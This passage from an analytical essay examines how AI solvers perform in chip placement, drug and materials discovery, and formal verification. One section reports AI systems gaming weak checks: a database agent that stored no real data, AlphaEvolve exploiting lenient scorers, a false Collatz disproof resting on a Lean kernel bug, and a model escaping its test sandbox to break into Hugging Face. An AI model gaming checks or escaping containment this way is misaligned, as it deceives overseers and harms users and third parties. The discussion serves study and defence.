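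In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who worked on Google's method, defend the proxy. They point out that an earlier version of this test found weak but mostly positive correlations, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal, the next word in a text. They add that in a separate project, similar proxies tracked the final measures. A noisy signal can be useful for training, but the BlackParrot layouts show that it is a poor basis for choosing the final design.

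### The dispute over Google's placer

Mirhoseini and colleagues published their method in *Nature* in June 2021. An AI model places the large components one at a time and is rewarded at the end with the negative of the proxy cost. They wrote that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least comparable to those of human experts on every key measure. They tested it on five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. The latest signal missed its deadline by less than in the human layout on all five blocks, and the wires were shorter on three. But the total delay of all late signals was greater on three.

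Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment, because Google kept the TPU blocks private. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt missing parts of the method and tested it on public designs, where annealing and human experts generally did better. A second team at Google had also found that well-tuned annealing did better, but Google declined to publish the team's paper.

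Markov's critique drew on both studies. He objected that the six-hour figure left out the 48 hours the model spent training on 20 other blocks. He argued that the timing improvements could be noise, since the method didn't optimize timing, which varied a lot between runs. He also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

Their reply is that Cheng and colleagues hadn't tested the published method:

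- The model had no practice on other chips, which they consider its main advantage.
- It had 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
- Some training runs stopped before the model had finished improving.
- The test designs used older manufacturing technology, for which the weights in the proxy cost probably needed adjusting.

They also report a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, in which their method beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Google used the method's layouts for 10 blocks in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. They criticize Markov for not disclosing that he had co-written the second Google team's paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated the complaints and published an addendum upholding the work in September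 2024. Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released a model already trained on other chips.

Cheng and colleagues' revised study addresses most of the technical objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes, twice the recommended training and some designs for 7-nanometre technology, but kept to 8 graphics processors because Google's documentation recommended that number. Across nine test cases, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had less total signal delay in six. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On one BlackParrot design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than three.

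The new experiments also weakened one criticism of Google. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues had found that AlphaChip benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool, but this time they found no such benefit.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025, and Google didn't provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. The evidence favours the critics on public designs. It is much weaker for Google's own chips, where a model trained on similar blocks may do better than on unfamiliar ones. A company would be reluctant to put inferior layouts into chips it depends on, but outsiders can't compare those layouts with the best alternatives.

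### Circuits designed by AI

AI systems' progress has been less controversial on steps with exact checks. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for the TPU. Adding two numbers from 0 to 7, for example, never gives more than 14, which fits in four bits, so a fifth output bit would be wasted. Google checked that the rewritten circuit still gave the same results, so it could accept the change without trusting AlphaEvolve, and it planned to use the circuit in a future chip. The saving was modest, since synthesis tools later in the process would have found it too.

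Other systems now attempt the whole process. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), AI agents designed two small processors, using about a million tokens for each, but engineers had to help with debugging and synthesis. Three months later, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete layout for a 1.48 GHz processor in 12 hours, without help. The paper estimates that the processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

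*ChipOmni* (November 2026) describes a larger design that combines a processor with memory and connections to other devices. Its agent also started from a description in ordinary language and worked without human intervention. The layout has about 224,000 logic cells, meets the manufacturing rules and its timing target, and matches its circuit. These checks can't detect whether the agent misread the description. Processors are also among the easier chips to specify, because published standards define what each instruction must do.

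### What a free solver would save

Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that it took about half of project time. Results don't seem to be improving. In the Siemens EDA survey, 5% of those working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, surveyed 320 people on such projects, many working on processors and AI accelerators, so the 5% figure may not represent the whole industry.

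AI use hasn't reversed the decline so far. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9% say it is broadly integrated into their work.

The table gives a rough estimate for a two-year project whose first manufactured version works. Verification takes about half the time before manufacture, as in the survey, and the other figures are guesses.

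| Work | Months now | Months with a free solver |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and overall design | 3 | 3 |
| Writing the logic | 3 | 1 |
| Verification | 9 | 4 |
| Placement, routing and timing | 4 | 1 |
| Manufacture | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **14** |

The project would finish about 1.7 times faster. Verification would take four months because people would still have to choose the properties and interpret failed checks.

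Some projects are already faster than this. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get an AI chip ready for manufacture, the same as the design and verification time left in the right-hand column. Reusing circuit blocks that worked in earlier chips can save companies a lot of time, and Huxiu describes such blocks as one of the industry's main barriers to newcomers.

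In placement, a solver that only found layouts with better proxy scores might not improve the chip, as the BlackParrot example shows. A perfect solver could choose the positions and wire routes together, and the timing program could then score the finished layout directly. This would remove the need for the proxy, which is used because routing takes too long to repeat for every candidate.

The result would still depend on the factory's models of its transistors and wires. A solver that optimized a chip's speed would use up any safety margin that the specification didn't protect, so small errors in those models would cause more failures. Finding the errors requires making chips and measuring them, which takes months however fast the solver is.

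Avoiding a second round of manufacture could save more time than speeding up any one step. If the first version fails, the project in the table needs at least five more months for manufacture and testing, which brings the total to at least 29 months. With a free solver, the project would take 14 months, about half as long, if the solver prevented the failure, and at least 19 months if it didn't.

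A solver could prevent failures that break a written rule, including most logic errors, which remain a major cause of extra rounds. But survey participants also blamed firmware, security, power and other system-wide problems. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can satisfy every formal property and still fail because of interactions that nobody had written down before engineers first switched on the chip.

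## Experimental science and physical engineering

Chip designers can calculate almost everything about a chip before anyone makes it, but biologists, chemists and most engineers can't do that with the things they design. A program can score a proposed drug, alloy or aircraft wing, but the score only predicts what an experiment would find. This puts most of their work no higher on the scale of formalizability than problems with an approximate model.

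No one seems to have directly measured how much scientific work people could turn into checkable problems, but how researchers spend their time gives a rough idea. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), about 29% of research time goes to gathering data, 28% to analysing it and 16% to writing and communicating. Analysis happens mostly on a computer, where a program can check at least some of the steps. Gathering data often means handling samples, animals or patients, and it accounts for only about 12% of the sessions analysed.

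### Proteins and drugs

Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. To design a new binder, one program proposes a molecule and another, usually a protein structure predictor, estimates whether it would fit the target protein. Computers can score thousands of designs this way before anyone makes one.

The laboratory then measures how tightly a design binds. The usual measure, K_D, is the concentration at which half the target molecules have a binder attached. At a concentration C, the share with a binder attached is

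C / (C + K_D)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a molecule with a K_D of 0.1 nM occupies 99% of its targets. One with a K_D of 107 nM occupies 9%, and one with a K_D of 1,000 nM occupies 1%. A project that accepts any binder with a K_D of 1,000 nM or less could count all three as hits.

Hit rates varied widely across four recent projects. *SeedProteo* (2025) and *ProteoCraft* (2026) designed proteins to bind targets that interest drug makers. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) targeted GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, for which nobody had reported a binder designed from scratch. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) used AI agents to design aptamers that bind the muscle protein myoglobin. Aptamers are short strands of genetic material that fold and bind to a target.

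| Project | Target | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SeedProteo* | Two therapeutic targets | Not broken down here | 70–80% |
| *ProteoCraft* | IFNAR2, an immune receptor | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| *Designing Protein Structures* | GM2A | 6 of 89 | 6.7% |
| *Aptamers*, third round | Myoglobin | 184 of 549 | 33.5% |

These figures aren't directly comparable. *ProteoCraft* counts only designs that cells produced, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, based on nine designs, runs from 14% to 79%. The GM2A figure leaves out three weaker binders. An earlier attempt on GM2A tested 30 designs and found no binders. If those designs had been as good as the later ones, the chance of all 30 failing would have been between 4% and 12%, depending on whether the weaker binders count, so the improvement is probably real.

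Computed scores are still a poor replacement for laboratory tests. The aptamer researchers compared 12 scores from nine tools with their third-round results. One of the tools, ViennaRNA, could screen out strands that folded badly, but it couldn't predict which strands would bind to myoglobin because it used no information about that protein.

The laboratory test also produced false positives. In the first round, 10.2% of the aptamers seemed to bind to myoglobin, but some were sticking to the test material instead. The researchers added a second test to remove these, and the hit rate fell to 3.7% before rising to 33.5% in the third round. An optimizer that used only the first test might have learned to design molecules that stick to the test material.

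Binding to the target is also only an early requirement for a drug, which has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid harming anything else and affect a process that matters in the disease. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and most of those had done well in the laboratory. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?* (Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues, 2025) quotes a news report that regulators had approved no drug discovered by AI and that many such drugs had failed in trials.

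Some results since then have been encouraging. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial was too small to establish that the drug works, but a trial of that size can justify a larger one.

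AI may also help by choosing better candidates from existing drugs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for drugs to treat liver scarring. In tests on human liver cells, two of the three drugs picked by Co-Scientist, an AI agent, worked, but neither of the two Peltz picked did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent is generally better than an expert, and drugs that work on cells in a dish may not work in patients.

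### New materials

A program that searches for new crystals usually starts by calculating their energies. It counts a compound as stable if no mixture of other known compounds, made from the same elements in the same proportions, has lower energy. Computers can apply this exact rule to millions of candidates.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable by this rule. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Critics soon disputed both claims. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed A-Lab's results and concluded that it had made no new materials.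 Its automated analysis of X-ray measurements had been unreliable, and about two-thirds of its reported successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds.

The disorder shows what the energy rule leaves out. The calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a hot furnace two elements may share the same positions at random. Randomness makes a structure more favourable as the temperature rises. If two elements share positions equally, the advantage per shared position is

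kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin, or about 730°C, this comes to 0.06 electronvolts. Suppose the ordered crystal has an energy 0.04 electronvolts lower per position. A program that compares energies at absolute zero will predict the ordered crystal, but the disordered one is more stable in the furnace.

A later project had a similar problem. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a system that generates materials with requested properties. Researchers used it to generate candidates with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, made one of them and measured 169. That is fairly accurate for a property prediction, and predicting properties is closer to what engineers want than predicting stability. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out later that year that the compound had been in the scientific literature since 1972 and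 was in MatterGen's training data.

A new, stable compound with the right property may still be too expensive, too toxic or too hard to make in bulk. Nelson and colleagues interviewed 32 materials and manufacturing researchers, who said that AI made searching for materials and processes faster and cheaper. But they found it unreliable where there was little existing data, which is often where the most unusual materials would be. *Conjecture Machines* treats the catalysts that an AI search ranks highest as leads that someone still has to make and measure.

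### Simulated machines

Engineers have been replacing experiments with calculations for a century. As Nelson and colleagues recount, aircraft designers once had to fly a new wing to find out how good it was, then learned to test scale models in wind tunnels, and later used computer simulations for early trials. These cheaper tests let them try more designs, but nobody trusts a new aircraft until it has flown safely many times.

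Simulating air accurately takes an enormous amount of computation. Turbulent air contains swirls of many sizes, and the number of grid points needed to capture the smallest ones grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, rises with the speed and size of the wing. For an airliner's wing, Re is around 50 million, so an exact simulation would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ points. Storing a single number for each would take 1.6 million terabytes. Engineers therefore use approximate formulas for the small swirls. Even a perfect solver for NP problems wouldn't help, because those are problems whose answers can be checked quickly, and here the check itself is slow.

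Fusion research shows how much a simulator's errors can matter. Battleday and Gershman count fusion reactor design among their "easy", already specified problems. At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists fire lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel to compress it until the atoms fuse. Their simulations predicted that the capsules would ignite, but a three-year campaign ended in 2012 without ignition. The best shots released a few thousand joules, while the lasers delivered more than 1.5 million. The simulations had underestimated the effects of uneven compression and of small defects in the capsules.

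A stronger solver would probably have found a capsule with an even higher simulated yield, and that capsule would probably have failed too. The physicists needed measurements from failed shots to find where the model was wrong. Before a shot in December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility combined simulations with data from earlier experiments and put the chance of ignition above 70%. The capsule released 3.15 million joules from 2.05 million joules of laser energy.

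### Using a laboratory as a checker

A field can make its problems more formal by building better simulators, as the fusion researchers did, or by agreeing on a shared test, as protein researchers did with the contest they have held since 1994. *ProtDBench* (2026) applies the idea of a shared test to the scoring programs. It compares the designs that two of these programs accept with laboratory results, so designers can see what share of the accepted designs bind and what share of the real binders each program rejects.

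A third way is to automate the laboratory, so that a solver can send it designs and get results back. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes one such laboratory at Northwestern University. The US National Science Foundation has provided $20 million for it, and the laboratory plans to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 205 a day at $67 each.

That is cheap for an experiment but far more expensive than checking a proof. In the table, Lean is assumed to take ten seconds to check an ordinary proof on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour. The delays in the other rows and the cost of the trial are rough guesses.

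| Check | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary proof | $0.00014 | 10 seconds |
| One protein in the planned laboratory | $67 | 3 weeks |
| One mid-stage drug trial | More than $10 million | 2 years |

By these figures, testing a protein costs about 480,000 times as much as checking a proof and takes about 180,000 times as long. The $67 is a target, and it leaves out any costs the grant doesn't cover.

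Testing many designs at once lowers the cost per design but not the delay. The aptamer researchers designed about 1,000 candidates for each round and tested them together. If a round takes three weeks, ten rounds take thirty weeks. Testing all 10,000 designs together would take three weeks, but no design could then be based on the results of others. In a counterexample-guided search, the delay limits how often the solver receives new results.

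Unlike a proof checker, a laboratory test also produces random errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs really bind, and a test detects 90% of binders but also passes 5% of the rest. About 9 real binders and 50 false ones will pass, so only 15% of the designs that pass really bind. If the errors are independent, that share would rise to 77% among designs that pass a second time. But the aptamers that stuck to the test material would have passed the same test every time, so only a different kind of test could have exposed them.

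Laboratory automation suits some fields much better than others. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive to build. *Conjecture Machines* adds that robots can't make cells grow faster or chemical reactions finish sooner.

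### More ideas than tests

If designs become easy to produce while experiments stay slow, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues found some evidence of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, published in September 2026 in *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

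According to DeepTech深科技, only 24% of the scientists surveyed named physical experiments and data collection as their main bottleneck, though this was the most common answer. The share was 30% among those in the physical sciences and engineering.

The survey has other limits. Hall notes that it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A backlog of weak ideas would do little harm, and progress could still speed up despite a backlog of good ones if scientists were testing the best ones first.

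The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In mathematics a check may mean running a proof through Lean, but in the physical sciences, Gamble points out, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

The survey also provides some evidence that AI is drawing scientists towards questions whose answers are easy to check. Nearly half of respondents said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. Many also said it had made their field more ambitious, so the overall effect isn't clear. A survey can't show how many important questions scientists have dropped as a result.

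### What economists expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on research differ widely. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would raise the productivity of the whole economy by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's figure excludes changes to the process of science, so the two predictions aren't directly comparable, but he excluded them because he thought large changes were unlikely within ten years.

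Agrawal and colleagues try to find a middle way. In their model, research productivity is the product of four terms:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

Each term measures how productive scientists are at that stage. If AI doubled the first three and did nothing for testing, productivity would rise eightfold.

The speedup bound gives a very different answer because it adds up the time each stage takes. Suppose the four stages take equally long and AI makes the first three ten times faster. The project then takes 1.3 units of time instead of 4, which is about 3 times faster. If the terms multiplied, it would be 1,000 times faster. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, blekhman uses the additive version and gives an example in which reading papers and coming up with hypotheses take only 5% of a project.

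Which calculation is right depends on whether AI only produces ideas sooner or also makes each experiment more likely to succeed. Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests a month and one idea in ten is correct. If it picks ideas at random, it will confirm about one a month, even with 100 to choose from. If AI can identify ten ideas that each have a 30% chance of being correct, the laboratory will confirm about three a month from the same number of tests. The ninefold rise in the aptamer hit rate between the second and third rounds is a gain of this kind, but the agents needed test results from the first two rounds to achieve it.

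Nelson and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Agrawal and colleagues that also suggests the benefits of AI in science depend heavily on how much testing people can do. In similar scenarios from Anthropic's study, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI abilities, and could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every stage that isn't physical. These scenarios rest on assumptions and aren't forecasts, and they cover two fields with very little laboratory work. If gathering data takes 29% of research time and can't be sped up, making everything else instantaneous would speed up research only 3.5-fold.

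There are few direct measurements. The best-known is a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they started using AI, but in May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data. In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them were enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers, and their expectations don't show whether discovery has sped up.

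### Could models replace most experiments?

Optimists reasonably reply to the argument about bottlenecks that better models could reduce the number of experiments needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could, and use them to plan a more informative next experiment. If a laboratory's hit rate rises from 6.7% to 75%, the average number of designs it must test for each success falls from 15 to 1.3.

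This has precedents. Wind tunnels and simulations replaced many test flights, and biologists now often use a predicted protein structure instead of measuring one. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced plans to phase out animal tests for some antibody drugs, and to replace them partly with computer models. In each case people could compare the model with many past measurements. Similarly, materials researchers told Nelson and colleagues that they trusted AI most where data was plentiful.

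To show that a model can replace an experiment in a new area, researchers would have to publish its predictions before anyone runs the tests. The predictions would need to match the results about as well as a repeat of the experiment would. The tests should include targets unlike those in the training data, since a high hit rate on familiar proteins is weak evidence of how the model will do on an unfamiliar one like GM2A.

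Researchers would also have to test some designs that the model rejected, to estimate how many working designs it missed. Suppose a laboratory tests the 100 best-scoring designs out of 10,000 and finds 40 binders. If it then tests 100 of the other 9,900 at random and none bind, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rest would. It could still have missed nearly 300 binders, some of which might be better than any of the 40. Ruling them out would take many more experiments, and laboratories short of capacity have little reason to test designs they expect to fail.

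For drugs, the most convincing evidence would be a failure rate in human trials well below nine in ten. Those trials take years, so the evidence will arrive slowly even if the models are already good enough.

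## What solvers have done when the specification or checker had a gap

A strong solver tries so many answers that it tends to find gaps nobody knew about. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found such gaps in lists of requirements, programs that score answers, a proof checker and the software around verified code.

### A database that stopped storing data

A key-value store is a simple database in which a program stores a value under a name, called a key, and later uses the key to retrieve it. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe Jitskit, a group of AI agents that writes a new key-value store for each combination of hardware and workload. They chose key-value stores partly because the correctness rule fits in one line: looking up a key must return the last value stored under it. They thought this rule was too simple for an agent to get around.

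In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, the store became roughly six times faster. The jump surprised a reviewer, who read the code. The test data came from a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had worked this out, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test read it. The recalculated values matched the originals, so the store passed the correctness tests.

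An example specification in the paper shows why storing seeds instead of values could save so much time. It has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, but allows 8 GB of memory, so most of the values would have to go on a slower drive. The seeds would take up only 4 GB and fit in memory. But real customers' data can't be recalculated from a seed, so the store would have lost it.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, find two faults in this case. No written requirement said that the store must keep whatever values it receives, and the tests used predictable values, unlike those of real users. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that fixing one fault would not necessarily have fixed the other. Better tests would probably have helped more, because an agent that must return unpredictable values has to keep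 them somewhere, even if no requirement mentions storage. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values and restarting the store during testing.

Other gaps were less dramatic. An agent with an "8 GB memory budget" used all 8 GB before any requests arrived, and its store crashed within 30 seconds. Another agent saw that the keys in its test data were closely spaced whole numbers and used each key directly as a storage position. That store would have returned wrong data without warning for most other kinds of keys. Liu and colleagues would accept this shortcut if the customer's keys were numbered that way and the specification said so.

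The researchers then added an AI auditor that regularly reads the code, looks for shortcuts and writes new tests. The resulting stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, so large speedups seem possible without cheating. These stores passed every test that the researchers and the auditor had thought of, but that doesn't prove they are correct, since the store that kept no data had also passed its tests.

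### Scoring programs that were too forgiving

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a team that included Terence Tao used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal was to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that scores as high as possible on some measure. A person writes the scoring program, and AlphaEvolve searches for objects that score well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

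AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring programs, behavior that Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One kind of mistake was to test a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, testing x² − x only at whole numbers would turn up no negative values, but the expression equals −¼ at x = ½.

Tao's blog post about the work, copied on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*, describes a second kind. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it, but their scoring program accepted distances that were nearly equal. If it allowed a difference of one millionth, for example, a polygon with eight corners in two tiny clusters of four would pass, because each corner is almost the same distance from all four corners in the other cluster. Tao found AlphaEvolve "extremely good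 at locating 'exploits'" of this sort.

The harm was small because the mathematicians could see that the object wasn't what they had meant and tighten the scoring program. The paper doesn't report how many of the 67 problems were affected.

A solver can produce a valid proof and still exploit a score that measures something the proof doesn't cover. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) describes a formally verified database engine, written by AI agents, that gives correct answers on every database. But some of its speed on a standard benchmark came from code that relied on how the benchmark numbers its rows.

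### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with help from AI, that Lean accepted as complete.

The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from a false one, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of his report, according to their own account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

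The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. In ordinary use this didn't matter, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same part. But a Lean file can include programs that send definitions straight to the kernel, and such a program could exploit the bug. The logic that Lean is based on was not at fault. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the exploit worked even through Comparator, the tool that automates much of Buzzard's list of checks.

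The last item on Buzzard's list is whether a second kernel agrees, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the disproof. Nanoda checked the part that Lean skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept that part anyway. Someone else had reported the bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

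Similar discoveries had come earlier in the year. In March, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin searched for proofs of falsehood in Rocq and Lean. A few days before the disproof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a narrower kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect people who used Comparator.

In September Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that could lead to a proof of "false", two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them using the company's internal models. The table shows how two other checkers fared: Nanoda, which is written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, which is written in Lean.

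| Bug | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| July, behind the Collatz disproof | Free of the bug, but an old version accepted the disproof for another reason | Has the same bug |
| September, first kernel bug | Rejects both known exploits | No result given |
| September, second kernel bug | Accepted the false proof | Probably free of the bug |
| September, runtime bug | Unaffected | Relies on the affected runtime |

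Lean4Lean had the July bug because that part of its code is adapted from the official kernel. A second checker helps most if it shares no code with the first. Even then, two checkers are less safe than simple probability suggests, because someone who knows about a bug in each can build a proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz disproof did. With random, independent errors, two checkers that each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would both accept only one in a trillion, but the bad proofs in these cases were not random.

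All three September bugs require a deliberately constructed input. They show that AI can find faults in a proof checker when someone asks it to, but they are weaker evidence that a solver would exploit such a fault while working on an ordinary theorem. The database agent and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, found their gaps during normal work.

### Faults outside the proof

The lean-zip test also found its faults outside the verified code. Before the test, kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation in case the AI agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Besides the memory error in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean up to then, the agent found that a tiny archive could crash the program if its contents were listed as several exabytes, far more than fits in memory. The standard unzip tool avoids this by first comparing the listed size with the size of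 the file. Earlier tests of the CompCert compiler similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps.

People found the same pattern before AI could do this kind of testing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which computers work together by exchanging messages. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. They found no bugs in the verified protocols, which supports both using proofs and testing whatever the proofs assume.

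A test's environment can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability inside a sandbox meant to keep the model off the internet. Krentsel and colleagues report that the model escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The testers assumed the sandbox was isolated, much as the proofs in the 2017 study assumed the code around them worked. The task rewarded answers and didn't require the model to find them inside the sandbox.

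### How often this happens

These cases show that AI systems find gaps in several kinds of check, but not how often they do. People publish striking failures but seldom write about runs in which nothing went wrong, and they can't report exploits they didn't notice.

The closest thing to a systematic count is *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied 30 programs that AI had rewritten to score better than a human-written original on a fixed set of workloads. It searched for other valid workloads on which each new program did worse, and found 49 weaknesses in all.

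| Weakness | Number found |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the original | 25 |
| Used much more memory | 11 |
| Crashed or gave an invalid result | 7 |
| Gave a worse solution | 6 |

One program assigns each AI model to a graphics processor. The original version has 45 lines and makes a single pass through the models. One AI-written replacement has 456 lines and tries many arrangements, so it scores better on the test workloads but becomes much slower as the number of processors grows.

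The count shows that such weaknesses are common in programs of this kind, but not how often a user would encounter one, because Zhou and colleagues were searching for bad workloads. A program that is slower on a few unusual workloads may still be the better choice.

Krentsel and colleagues cite two figures that are easier to interpret as rates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI to fix, 7.8% of the patches the benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. In 3 of 141,006 test runs, or about 0.002%, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered real organizations' systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. The first figure includes ordinary wrong answers that passed weak tests, and the second counts only break-ins, so neither is the share of answers that exploit a gap.

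Measuring that share would require randomly sampling accepted answers and carefully inspecting each one. If inspectors found no exploits in 300 answers, the true rate would be below 1% with about 95% confidence, provided they could recognize an exploit.

### Were the gaps caught in time?

An optimist could reply that people caught all these gaps and have fixed many of them, some very quickly. Each fix also makes the next exploit harder. A public test suite for Lean checkers now includes false proofs, such as Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* describes a new checker, written from scratch, that gave no wrong answers on the suite but reached no verdict on a few tests. Trying to verify a checker can also help. The project behind *Lean4Lean* (2024) has proved parts of a Lean kernel correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug, since fixed.

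However, the published cases are the ones that someone caught, and the one at Hugging Face was caught only after the break-in. Several were also easy to notice. The reviewer read the database code because a sixfold speedup was surprising, and might not have looked into a 10% speedup. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract experts, who might not check a false proof of an obscure lemma.

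Fixing a gap can also show that part of the improvement was not real. When Zhou and colleagues penalized programs for the weaknesses their search had found, the final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their scores improved less. In some cases the best robust program was close to the human-written original.

Proofs have an advantage over most other answers because people can recheck them after fixing the checker. Kiota can check all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. A newly discovered bug in the kernel is therefore a reason to recheck old proofs with updated, independent checkers, and the valid ones should pass. But if a company had stored customer data in the database that kept only seeds, fixing the tests afterwards would not have recovered the data.

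## How well specifications can be written and checked

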